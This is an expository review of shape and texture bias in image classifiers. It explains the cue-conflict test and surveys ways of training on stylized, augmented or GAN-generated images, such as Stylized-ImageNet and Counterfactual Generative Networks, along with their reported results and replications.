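# Shape and texture bias in vision models trained on generated images

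## What shape bias is and how the cue-conflict test measures it

Shape bias is the tendency of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, to go by an object's shape rather than its texture (surface pattern) when the two disagree. The standard illustration is a photograph of a cat that keeps its contours but has an elephant's grey, wrinkled skin in place of fur. People nearly always go by shape and call it a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made this picture for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* and gave it to ResNet-50, a widely used neural network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. For the unaltered photograph, it had assigned 71.1% to tabby cat.

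The result conflicted with a common account of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes ResNet-50. In that account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Some earlier findings had already fit this account poorly. CNNs could still classify pictures whose overall layout had been scrambled, and they did poorly on sketches, which have outlines but no surface texture. Texture alone also seemed to be enough to classify many ImageNet photographs. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had built a network that processes an image only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which can show a bit of fur but hardly a whole cat. Geirhos and colleagues report that the correct class was among this network's top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an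 ordinary ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, such as the line of a cat's jaw. They define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so that one patch looks much like any other. Elephant hide fits this definition. A picture crammed with bottles also fits, which is how the test gets a "bottle texture" even though a single bottle is not a texture.

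### Building the test

To test whether networks rely on shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from images by using black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on such images simply because they differ so much from its training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another and are designed to look reasonably like photographs.

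The test uses 16 everyday classes: five kinds of animal (cat, dog, bear, elephant, bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane) and six other objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock, keyboard). The shapes come from 160 colour photographs, ten per class, each of a single object on a white background. The textures come from 48 images, three per class. For animals these are mostly patches of skin or fur, and for manufactured things they show many copies of the object crowded together. All four networks in the study had to classify each source image correctly on its own, and the researchers replaced any image that failed. If a network can't recognize elephant hide by itself, its failure to classify a cat covered in that hide as an elephant doesn't show whether it prefers shape or texture.

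Style transfer then combines the two by redrawing a shape image with the colours and local patterns of a texture image while keeping the shape image's layout. The 160 shapes and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs. A volunteer needs 47 minutes for 1,280 images and would need close to five hours for all of them, so the researchers used a balanced selection. They made five images from randomly drawn sources for each of the 256 combinations of a shape class with a texture class, which gives 1,280 in total and 80 for every shape class. In 16 of those combinations the two classes are the same, as when a bicycle receives a bicycle texture. These 80 images contain no conflict, so the analysis leaves them out and scores are calculated from the other 1,200.

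An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, many of them very specific (dozens are dog breeds), while the test has only 16. Geirhos and colleagues use WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from specific to general, to map these classes to the 16, so "tabby cat" counts as "cat". The protocol now in common use restricts the network's answer to the 16 classes. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, scored nine versions of the network ResNet-34 by taking the highest-scoring of the 16. Under that rule, a network could not answer "indri", which was the second guess for the elephant-skinned cat.

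Each image can now end in one of three ways. The model names the shape class, or the texture class, or one of the other 14. Shape bias uses only the first two:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Texture bias is one minus shape bias. Suppose a classifier predicts the shape class on 200 of the 1,280 images, the texture class on 600, and some other class on 480 (assuming for simplicity that all 1,280 contain a conflict). Its shape bias is 200/(200 + 600) = 0.25. The 480 other predictions are excluded from this calculation, but they count in shape accuracy and texture accuracy, which are the shares of all test images on which the model predicts the shape class or the texture class. Here, those are 15.6% and 46.9%.

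If a new training method cuts the texture decisions from 600 to 200 and leaves the shape decisions at 200, shape bias doubles to 0.5, even though the classifier recognizes no more shapes than before. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out this ambiguity in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. It is one of several criticisms of the test, and a good reason to ask for the shape and texture accuracies whenever someone reports a change in shape bias.

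### People and networks on the test

Ten people took the test in 2018 under conditions meant to make the comparison with networks fair. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit the further processing that a human brain can do but these networks cannot. The volunteers then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither cue and said there was no right or wrong answer. Of the responses that matched one of the two cues, 95.9% matched the shape.

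The four ImageNet networks favored texture instead. Shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, the oldest of them, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude a substantial part of the images, which were hard for both people and networks and produced answers that matched neither cue. The gap between people and networks is still too wide to be explained by the instructions. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten other volunteers to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, they still chose shapes to a substantial degree. ImageNet is not solely responsible either, since a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, showed a similar texture bias.

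A stronger shape bias also goes with more human-like mistakes, at least on these images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared people with four CNNs using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two observers err on the same images only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely. The networks had shape biases of 20.5, 21.4, 34.7 and 81.4%, with kappa values of 0.066, 0.068, 0.098 and 0.195 respectively. Four networks is a small sample. Even the highest kappa is low, so a network can follow shape most of the time and still err on quite different images than people do.

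The 2018 numbers have held up very well for the network they describe. Kim, Lee and colleagues, who are critics of the test, reran it in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) and obtained a texture bias of 0.77 for an ImageNet ResNet-50, which makes a shape bias of 0.23. There is more disagreement about what such a score means, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the main finding altogether.

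Larger models trained on photographs with captions show a stronger shape bias. The best known is CLIP, which learns to match images with their accompanying text. OpenCLIP is its open-source counterpart. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured a shape bias of 60% for ViT-H-14, a large OpenCLIP model they had chosen as the most human-like available, against 96% for people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, had found about the same figure for one of the original CLIP models, and between 52.9% and 73.8% for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Changing only the wording of the question could lower the score to 49% or raise it to 72%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which used a separate set of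 conflict images, also reports that standard vision models mostly follow texture and that guidance from language moves them towards shape. However, Kim and colleagues found that smaller OpenCLIP models had no clear preference on the cue-conflict test. Overall, strong caption-trained models now favour shape somewhat, but far less than people do.

Training on real photographs can produce a much stronger shape bias than this if the images are degraded early in training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated the developing eyesight of a child. Their networks began with images that had heavy blur, faint colour and no weak contrasts, and the images became clearer as training went on. With 1.5 million photographs, ordinary training gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99% on normal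 images. One version of the curriculum raised these to 0.70 and 65.03%. Another, tuned mainly for shape, reached a shape bias of 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old. (Lu and colleagues summarize scores class by class, so small differences from other studies mean little.) In a smaller experiment, blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, while removing weak contrasts alone raised it to 0.73.

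Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images without retraining their OpenCLIP model, and its shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the blur. Blur removes high-frequency detail, the fine variation between neighbouring pixels that carries much of an image's texture. Any claim that generated images make a classifier more shape-biased therefore needs to rule out the possibility that the images simply lack fine detail, which a filter could have removed from other images for less money.

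### Generated training images

A generator is a model that produces images, and two families of generator matter for this subject. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The first turns random numbers into an image. The second learns to distinguish real photographs from the first network's images, and training uses its outputs to improve the first network. After training, the second network is no longer needed, and the first can produce any number of images.

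A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts in many small steps. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides every step. Doshi and colleagues made their test pictures with DeepFloyd-IF, a diffusion system that first generates an image at 64 by 64 pixels, then runs a second diffusion at 256 by 256 that starts from the smaller image. Any detail too fine for the smaller image has to come from the second stage.

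Three kinds of generated image have served to train classifiers:

- Stylized photographs are real photographs redrawn by style transfer. The layout and the label come from the photograph, and the surface comes from some other picture, such as a painting.
- GAN samples come whole from the generator, with the requested class as the label.
- Text-to-image samples also come whole from the generator. Their label is the class name in the prompt, say "a photo of a tabby cat".

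Training on stylized photographs raises shape bias, as one would expect. When a cat can appear in any painter's style, texture no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to rely on something else. The effect of the other two kinds of images is harder to predict. A generator trained on photographs learns to put elephant skin on elephants, so shape and texture both still predict the label. If the generator draws outlines better than surfaces, a classifier trained on its images may lean towards shape. If it renders fur well but often gets the number of legs wrong, the classifier could lean towards texture instead. Experiments are needed to find out which happens.

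### Confidence

A classifier returns a probability for every class as well as an answer. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, so for the cat in elephant skin ResNet-50 was wrong (by human lights) with a confidence of 63.9%. Confidence is useful if it tracks accuracy: of all the answers that come with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure of failure in this respect is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes in each bin the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

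ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If half of a model's predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have an average confidence of 0.65 and are right 60% of the time, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.125. Because ECE is an average, a model may have a low ECE on ordinary photographs, where texture and shape nearly always agree, and still misclassify a real object with an unusual surface with high confidence.

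That possibility is why the choice of cue matters in practice. A classifier that relies on texture is weakest on such objects. If training on generated images could shift it towards shape, it might avoid some of these mistakes, or at least make them with less confidence. The first question is whether training on generated images changes which cue a model relies on.

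## Stylized-ImageNet: training on photographs redrawn as paintings

After finding a texture bias in networks trained on photographs, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing all of ImageNet in the styles of paintings. Training ResNet-50 on the new dataset raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Stylized-ImageNet became the usual point of comparison for later work on shape bias.

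### Making the dataset

Geirhos and colleagues gave each ImageNet photograph one painting, drawn at random from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings on the data-science site Kaggle. They cut the largest possible square from the painting, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and merged it with the photograph by a style-transfer method called adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN). The method has three steps:

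1. A pretrained network converts both pictures into feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one kind of local pattern, such as a fine diagonal stripe, appears at each position.
2. For every map, AdaIN computes the mean and the standard deviation over all positions. It then rescales the photograph's map to give it the painting's mean and standard deviation.
3. Another network converts the altered maps back into a picture.

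With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, the rescaling is:

new map = σ(painting) × (photograph's map − μ(photograph)) / σ(photograph) + μ(painting)

The mean and standard deviation describe how much of a pattern a picture contains and how unevenly it is spread, but not where it is. Replacing them changes the surface of the whole picture but leaves the high and low points of each map in place, so the outline of a cat usually survives.

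Each photograph takes its style from a painting chosen without regard to the photograph's label, so P(style | class) = P(style) for every class. Style therefore doesn't help a network predict the class, and the network has to use whatever the redrawing left intact, which is mostly shape.

This argument assumes that AdaIN removes the original texture. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with Brendel and Bethge's network, which classifies images using only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top-five accuracy fell from 70.0% on photographs to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet. Guessing would give 0.5%, so small patches still carry a little information about the class. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, which can use the whole image.

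A slower method than AdaIN produced the cue-conflict images. It adjusts each picture over many rounds, which would have taken far too long for more than a million photographs. Because the two methods differ, a network can't do well on the test just by learning AdaIN's quirks. Still, both are forms of style transfer, so the training images resemble the test images more than photographs do.

### Accuracy, object detection and corrupted images

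Geirhos and colleagues compared four ways of training ResNet-50: on photographs, on stylized images, on both together, and on both together followed by fine-tuning (further training) on photographs alone. Every network trained on stylized images started from one already trained on photographs, because this worked better than starting from scratch. The "stylized only" network was therefore trained first on photographs, then on stylized images alone for 60 passes through the data.

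The 2018 paper doesn't report shape bias scores for the two networks trained on both kinds of image, so the table uses the scores of the four networks in *Beyond accuracy*. The network at 20.5% is probably the fine-tuned one.

| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection (higher is better) | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
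| Stylized only | 81.4% | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | probably 20.5% | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

ImageNet accuracy is the share of ordinary photographs for which the network's first choice is correct (top-1 accuracy). The detection score comes from Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark for drawing boxes around objects. Corruption error comes from ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression.

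Training only on stylized images lowers accuracy on real photographs by 16 points, because texture is a useful cue in photographs and the network has learned not to rely on it. Adding photographs to the training set restores nearly all of the accuracy but removes most of the shape bias. This is expected, because texture is again useful for predicting the class in half of the training images.

The results of Geirhos and colleagues fit poorly with the claim in their paper's subtitle that stronger shape bias improves detection and robustness. The network with by far the strongest shape bias detects objects no better than the ordinary one, and its corruption error is slightly higher. The best detector is the fine-tuned network, which (if the 20.5% is its score) relies on texture as much as a network trained without the paintings.

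However, the stylized-only network makes many more mistakes on clean photographs, so an equal corruption error means that corrupting the image adds fewer mistakes. In separate experiments with gradually increasing distortion, it beat the ordinary network on almost every type. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings are full of sharp edges that the network learns to depend on. On ImageNet-C, too, it did better under Gaussian noise, with an error of 71.2 against the ordinary network's 79.8, but worse under defocus blur, with 88.8 against 74.7.

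### Taking styles from other photographs

Paintings are an odd source of texture for a network that will classify photographs. Two later methods take both the shape and the texture from ImageNet photographs, so a chimpanzee may be given the surface of a lemon. These training images are similar to the cue-conflict images. Because the texture now comes from an ImageNet class too, it is no longer obvious whether the label should be "chimpanzee", "lemon" or both.

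Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, tried all three. Their preferred version splits the label:

label = γ × (shape class) + (1 − γ) × (texture class)

With γ = 0.8, the network should assign 80% of its probability to chimpanzee and 20% to lemon. This is meant to keep the network using both shape and texture, because each fails on some classes. For example, a network trained to follow shape misclassified a fur coat as a poncho, while one trained to follow texture classified it as an Egyptian cat. Lemons and oranges are also hard to tell apart without texture.

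Li and colleagues trained on these pairs together with ordinary photographs. Their networks kept separate normalization settings for the two kinds of image and used only the settings for photographs at test time. This protects accuracy well. ResNet-50 scored 76.4% after ordinary training, 76.2% when the pairs carried only shape labels, and 76.9% when they carried both shape and texture labels. For the larger ResNet-152, using both labels raised accuracy from 78.6% to 79.8%. Doubling the length of ordinary training could produce less than half of that gain. On sketches, ResNet-50 scored 28.4% with both labels, about the same as with shape labels alone (27.9%) and well above ordinary training (23.8%). On a test of recognizing materials, it did better with both labels than with shape labels alone or ordinary training.

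Its corruption error fell from 75.0 to 67.5, a larger drop than Stylized-ImageNet achieved in any combination with photographs, although the baselines differ slightly.

*StyleAugment* (Chun and Park, 2021) kept only the shape label. Chun and Park objected that the paintings in Stylized-ImageNet often destroy a photograph's content, and that each photograph is only ever paired with one painting. Their method shuffles the batch, the group of images that a network processes in one training step, and redraws each photograph in the style of the one it is matched with. The network trains on the originals and the redrawn copies together, and each photograph gets a different style the next time it is used. Texture becomes misleading rather than just uninformative, because it often belongs to a wrong class.

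On a small version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 93.8% on clean images and 65.3% on corrupted ones. Ordinary training gave 90.8% and 54.2%, and Stylized-ImageNet gave 88.4% and 61.1%. On the full ImageNet, the method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from 36.2% to 43.6% but lowered it on clean images from 76.1% to 73.8%. Chun and Park suspect the drop is partly because they left out the usual colour changes during training, which the baseline included.

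When Chun and Park replaced AdaIN with a method that transfers colour and lighting but leaves texture and edges largely unchanged, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 65.3% to 57.0%, most of the way back to the level of ordinary training. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from changing texture. Mixing the labels as Li and colleagues did lowered accuracy on corrupted images less, to 62.0%, and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Using a different optimizer, the rule that updates a network's weights, raised accuracy on corrupted images to 72.5% without any change to the images, so comparisons between papers with different training set-ups may be misleading.

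Neither study reports a shape bias. Other researchers have since applied restyling to street scenes, where a network must label every pixel.

### Whether shape bias causes the robustness

Stylized training makes texture useless as a clue, which pushes a network towards using shape. It also exposes the network to a great variety of surfaces, which might by itself make it more robust to noise and fog. Separating these effects requires training images that encourage the use of shape without adding variety.

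In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) used edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that a separate network extracts from photographs. Edge maps contain outlines but no texture. The team trained a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, first with edge maps alone and then with edge maps and photographs together. They did the same with stylized images in place of edge maps.

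Training on stylized images and training on edge maps both increased the reliance on shape, with edge maps having a slightly larger effect. The network trained on photographs assigned 63 of 400 cue-conflict images to the shape class, the one trained with stylized images 144, and the one trained with edge maps 155. These are counts of shape decisions, so they can't rise merely because texture decisions fall. Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern when they cut photographs into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which ruins the overall shape but leaves most of the texture. Accuracy on the shuffled pictures was 67.2% after training on photographs, 38.5% with stylized images and 34.1% with edge maps.

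A strong shape bias is not enough to make a network robust. Training with edge maps produced at least as strong a shape bias as training with stylized images, and the same accuracy on clean images, but only the stylized images consistently improved performance on corrupted images.

Shape bias doesn't seem to be necessary for robustness either. Mummadi and colleagues also applied painting styles to the edge maps, which produced the strongest shape bias of all their datasets. They then blended each of these pictures half and half with the original photograph, which restored the natural texture. Shape bias dropped sharply, but robustness was the best they obtained. They concluded that robustness comes from variety of style in images that stay close to real photographs, and that shape bias is a by-product.

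The evidence would be stronger with more classes and larger networks, but the 2018 results support the same conclusion. In those results too, the most robust network had trained on both stylized images and photographs, and its shape bias was modest.

Another of their experiments suggests that the shift in preference requires only a small change to the network. They took a network trained on photographs and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift the signals in its normalization layers. Doing this on stylized images raised shape bias considerably, and doing it on corrupted images considerably improved robustness. The network must already have had features that respond to shape but made little use of them.

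Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, tested whether the reported improvements are larger than the chance differences between training runs. They trained networks ten times with each of eight methods, including ordinary training, Stylized-ImageNet and the double labels of Li and colleagues. Chance had a large effect. On edge drawings, ordinary training scored 32.6% if one picked each run's best checkpoint in hindsight, and 22.6% if one picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on photographs, as one would have to in practice.

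They then ranked the methods on every test set and compared the average ranks. When they left out test sets made in the same way as any method's training images, no method was significantly better than ordinary training.

That result is easy to overread because it is based on ranks, which don't reflect the size of a difference. A gain of 36 points counts no more than a gain of one, and a handful of test sets gives the comparison little statistical power. Kalischek and colleagues themselves warn that failing to find a difference doesn't prove two methods equal. Their results on the cue-conflict test do show a clear difference. Stylized training raised shape accuracy from 22.2% to 53.7%, with standard deviations between runs of 0.9 and 1.4 points, while double labels raised it only to 28.9%. The large drop in corruption error that Li and colleagues obtained therefore came with only a small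 increase in the use of shape.

The ten runs are evidence against the idea that stylized training improves shape recognition in general. It raised accuracy on edge drawings from 22.6% to 58.4%, but accuracy on black silhouettes, which show only an object's outline, was 46.9%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary training. The networks may have learned to follow the sharp lines inside an object, which remain in a painted picture but are missing from a silhouette.

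### Shape bias without redrawn images

Before crediting a rise in shape bias to generated images, one has to know how much the score can change without them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that it can change quite a lot.

Random cropping, a routine step in training, is one cause of texture bias. To get more variety out of each photograph, programmers usually cut out a random piece covering 8% to 100% of its area and enlarge it to full size. A small piece of a cat photograph may show only fur. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in three other networks.

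They then kept random crops and altered the photographs in simple ways, each applied to half of the images. Random noise raised shape bias to 30.7%, strong colour changes to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%, while rotating the images had no effect. The gains accumulate when one adds the alterations one after another:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape accuracy | Texture accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
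|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour changes | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times the training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape accuracy more than triples from the first row to the last, so the higher shape bias comes partly from more correct shape decisions as well as fewer texture decisions. With colour changes, blur and noise, the network reaches about the same shape bias as a ResNet-50 trained on both stylized images and photographs, with slightly higher accuracy and no style transfer. The benefit outside the cue-conflict test levels off early. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 29.8% by the time noise was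 added, but only to 30.5% by the last row, although shape bias rose from 36% to 62% between those two rows.

Lu and colleagues take this approach further with developmental training, in which photographs start out degraded and slowly become clear. The most effective part is the removal of weak contrasts. A Fourier transform breaks each image down into waves of different widths, and the procedure deletes every wave whose strength falls below a threshold. This threshold is a small fraction of the strongest wave's strength, and it is lowered as training progresses. Deleting the faint waves removes mostly texture and keeps the layout of the object, which the strong waves carry. A compromise between the most accurate version and the most shape-biased one reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. Showing the same degradations in shuffled order produced a weaker shape bias.

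These networks were also more robust. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, they were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks, and removing weak contrasts again contributed most. This still doesn't show that shape bias causes robustness, because a single treatment changed both, as stylization does.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks that score high on cue-conflict images do well on a very different test of shape. IllusionBench consists of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene together form one of 16 simple shapes, much as clouds can form a face. The cue-conflict score is a doubtful predictor of performance on this test, partly because masking backgrounds raises the score about as much as stylized training does. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.71% of the pictures, one trained on style-transferred images in 14.32%, and the most shape-biased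 of the developmental networks in 36.21%. Inside the style-trained network, pictures of the same scene still lay close together whatever shape they contained, so it had learned to disregard an object's texture without learning to recognize how separate parts form a whole.

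## Counterfactual Generative Networks: GAN images with shape, texture and background chosen separately

*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) describes a generator that sets an object's shape, its texture and the background separately. Each of the three takes its own class label, so the generator can produce a mushroom with the texture of a barrel in the surroundings of a grey whale. Sauer and Geiger call such pictures counterfactual images. Style transfer, by contrast, repaints the whole photograph, including the background.

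In the paper's motivating example, most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a classifier can learn to predict "cow" when it detects grass. It may then fail on a purple cow on the moon. Relying on texture is a similar shortcut, which works as long as the usual combinations of shape, texture and background hold.

### How the generator works

The system contains three networks, and each starts as a copy of BigGAN, a GAN that produces pictures of any ImageNet class from random numbers. Further training gives each copy one job. The first produces a mask m, which is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere. The second produces f, an image filled with the object's texture from edge to edge. The third produces b, a background without the object. A fixed formula then blends them at every pixel:

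x = m × f + (1 − m) × b

Where the mask is 1, the pixel comes from the texture image, and where it is 0, from the background.

No dataset supplies correct masks and textures for all 1,000 classes, so the training signal comes from BigGAN itself. An unaltered BigGAN receives the same random numbers and the same label as the three networks, and the blended image has to match its picture. The reconstruction loss measures the mismatch (a loss is a number that training tries to make small). On its own, this loss has a trivial solution. The mask can be 1 everywhere while the texture network simply outputs the whole BigGAN picture. Three further losses are there to prevent such solutions:

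- The shape loss has two terms. One is the binary entropy of each mask value, −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m), which is 0 when m is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes every pixel to one side. The other penalizes masks that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the image.
- The texture loss takes 36 patches of 15 by 15 pixels from the places where the mask is closest to 1, lays them out in a 6 by 6 grid and enlarges the grid to full size. The texture image has to resemble this grid, so the scenery in it gradually turns into more fur or wood.
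- The background loss uses U2-Net, a pretrained network that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture. Training minimizes U2-Net's response to the background image, and the object shrinks until it is gone.

U2-Net also helps to produce the mask. Training the system took 12 hours on one graphics card and used no photographs directly, although BigGAN had been trained on ImageNet.

Sauer and Geiger switched off one loss at a time and computed the Inception score, which is high when a pretrained classifier assigns each generated image to a class with high confidence and the images cover many classes. The full system scored 130.2, compared with 202.9 for BigGAN. Without the texture loss the score rose to 198.4, but only because the mask covered about 90% of the image and the texture network reproduced BigGAN's pictures. In a replication, Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility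 Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, did not see the mask grow this way, but they did find scenery left in the texture images, so the texture loss still seems necessary.

### Training a classifier with three heads

While the generator trains, its three networks always receive the same label. To make counterfactual images, Sauer and Geiger draw a label for each network independently. With 1,000 classes, this allows a billion combinations, and the random numbers vary the images within each one. As in Stylized-ImageNet, the texture gives no information about the shape class, but here the background doesn't either.

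A counterfactual image has three correct labels, one each for shape, texture and background. The classifier is a ResNet-50 with three heads, which are separate final layers that each turn the same features into class scores. For the picture described above, the shape head learns to predict "mushroom", the texture head "barrel" and the background head "grey whale". For an ordinary photograph, the three heads are trained so that their average output matches the single label. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, and each batch in this further training contained 256 photographs and 256 counterfactual images.

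| Classifier | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 21.39% | 76.13% |
| Shape head | 54.82% | not reported |
| Texture head | 16.67% | not reported |
| Background head | 22.89% | not reported |
| Average of the three heads | not reported | 73.98% |

The 73.98% accuracy is for the whole ensemble, while the 54.82% shape bias is for the shape head alone. The shape head's accuracy could be much lower, so a single classifier may not reach that shape bias with a loss of only two points of accuracy. Sauer and Geiger also don't report shape accuracy or texture accuracy, so part of the rise in shape bias may only reflect fewer texture decisions.

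The 38-point difference in shape bias between the heads still shows that the same features can support either preference, because the heads share every layer except the last. Mummadi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by retraining only normalization layers. The result also avoids a weakness of Stylized-ImageNet, whose images are made by style transfer, as the test images are. Sauer and Geiger made their training images by a quite different method, and the preference for shape carried over to the test.

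It carried over only in part. Texture was no help to the shape head on any counterfactual image, but almost half of the head's shape-or-texture decisions still followed texture. One likely reason is that each batch also included photographs, where texture remains a good clue.

To test reliance on backgrounds, Sauer and Geiger used images in which objects were cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 86.2% when the background came from a photograph of the same class and 78.9% when it came from a random class, a gap of 7.3 points. With counterfactual training, the scores were 83.4% and 80.1%, a gap of 3.3 points. Of the 4-point reduction, 2.8 points came from lower accuracy on same-class backgrounds and 1.2 points from higher accuracy on random ones.

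### Ordinary GAN samples as a control

Adding counterfactual images also enlarges the training set, which might have helped regardless of what the images showed. To check this, Sauer and Geiger compared them with ordinary GAN samples on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour plays the role of texture. In the training set, each digit has its own colour, with very little variation. In the test set, the colours are random, so only the shape identifies the digit.

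A network trained on the coloured digits alone got 99.5% right on the training set and 35.9% on the test set, where guessing would give 10%. Adding ordinary GAN samples raised the test accuracy to 40.7%, and adding counterfactual samples raised it to 95.1%. The experiment had two harder versions. In double-coloured MNIST, the background colour also indicates the digit. Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped textures on the digit and veined textures behind it.

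| Training images | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With ordinary GAN samples | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| With counterfactual samples | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Replication, ordinary GAN samples | 41.5% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Replication, counterfactual samples | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |

The last two rows are from Bagad and colleagues, who used the generator that Sauer and Geiger had already trained. Their Wildlife result rose to 81.4% when they left out the original images.

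Ordinary samples fail because a GAN learns to imitate its training set. If every zero there is red, a green zero is easy to recognize as generated, so the GAN learns to make red ones. The samples therefore repeat the link between colour and digit:

P(colour | digit) in the samples ≈ P(colour | digit) in the training set

Training on them gives a classifier more images, but nothing new that would teach it to ignore colour. In the counterfactual samples, P(colour | digit) = P(colour), so colour gives no information about the digit.

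The counterfactual generator's training data contained no green zeros. It can still generate one because Sauer and Geiger built the separation of colour and shape into the system, which composes each image from a mask, a texture and a background. On MNIST, for instance, the texture network's last layer cuts its output into patches and shuffles them, so the texture cannot carry the shape of a digit.

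The digit results suggest that, for photographs, ordinary generated images could change shape bias only through the generator's errors, such as poorly drawn fur. This extrapolation is uncertain because Sauer and Geiger don't report the shape bias of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary BigGAN samples, and colour is much more tightly linked to digit in coloured MNIST than texture is to class in ImageNet.

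### Replications and limits

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the ImageNet experiment with about 35,000 photographs instead of more than a million. Bagad and colleagues obtained shape biases of 49.1% for the shape head, 20.5% for the texture head and 25.7% for the background head. The order matches the original, but the gap between the shape and texture heads is about 29 points instead of 38. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, found no gain in shape bias, with 47.0% for the shape head and 48.1% for their baseline. Their result is hard to interpret. The baseline's shape bias is about twice what other researchers measure for a ResNet-50. Their three-headed classifier also recognized only 11.36% of ordinary test photographs, against 73.12% for the baseline, so it had not learned the task well enough to show much about the cue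 it relies on.

Ankit and colleagues found a more serious problem in their digit experiments. With Sauer and Geiger's own generator, accuracy on coloured MNIST was 96.98%, but with a generator they trained themselves it fell to 68.96%. They suspect that the published settings differ from those used for the original results. Bagad and colleagues also had trouble at this step. Some of the masks collapsed into a black disc with a white border, and the classifier was more accurate when more digits had intact masks. Adding a loss that penalized mask pixels near the edge of the image raised accuracy to 89.8%. The method therefore depends on separating shape cleanly from colour, which training does not reliably achieve.
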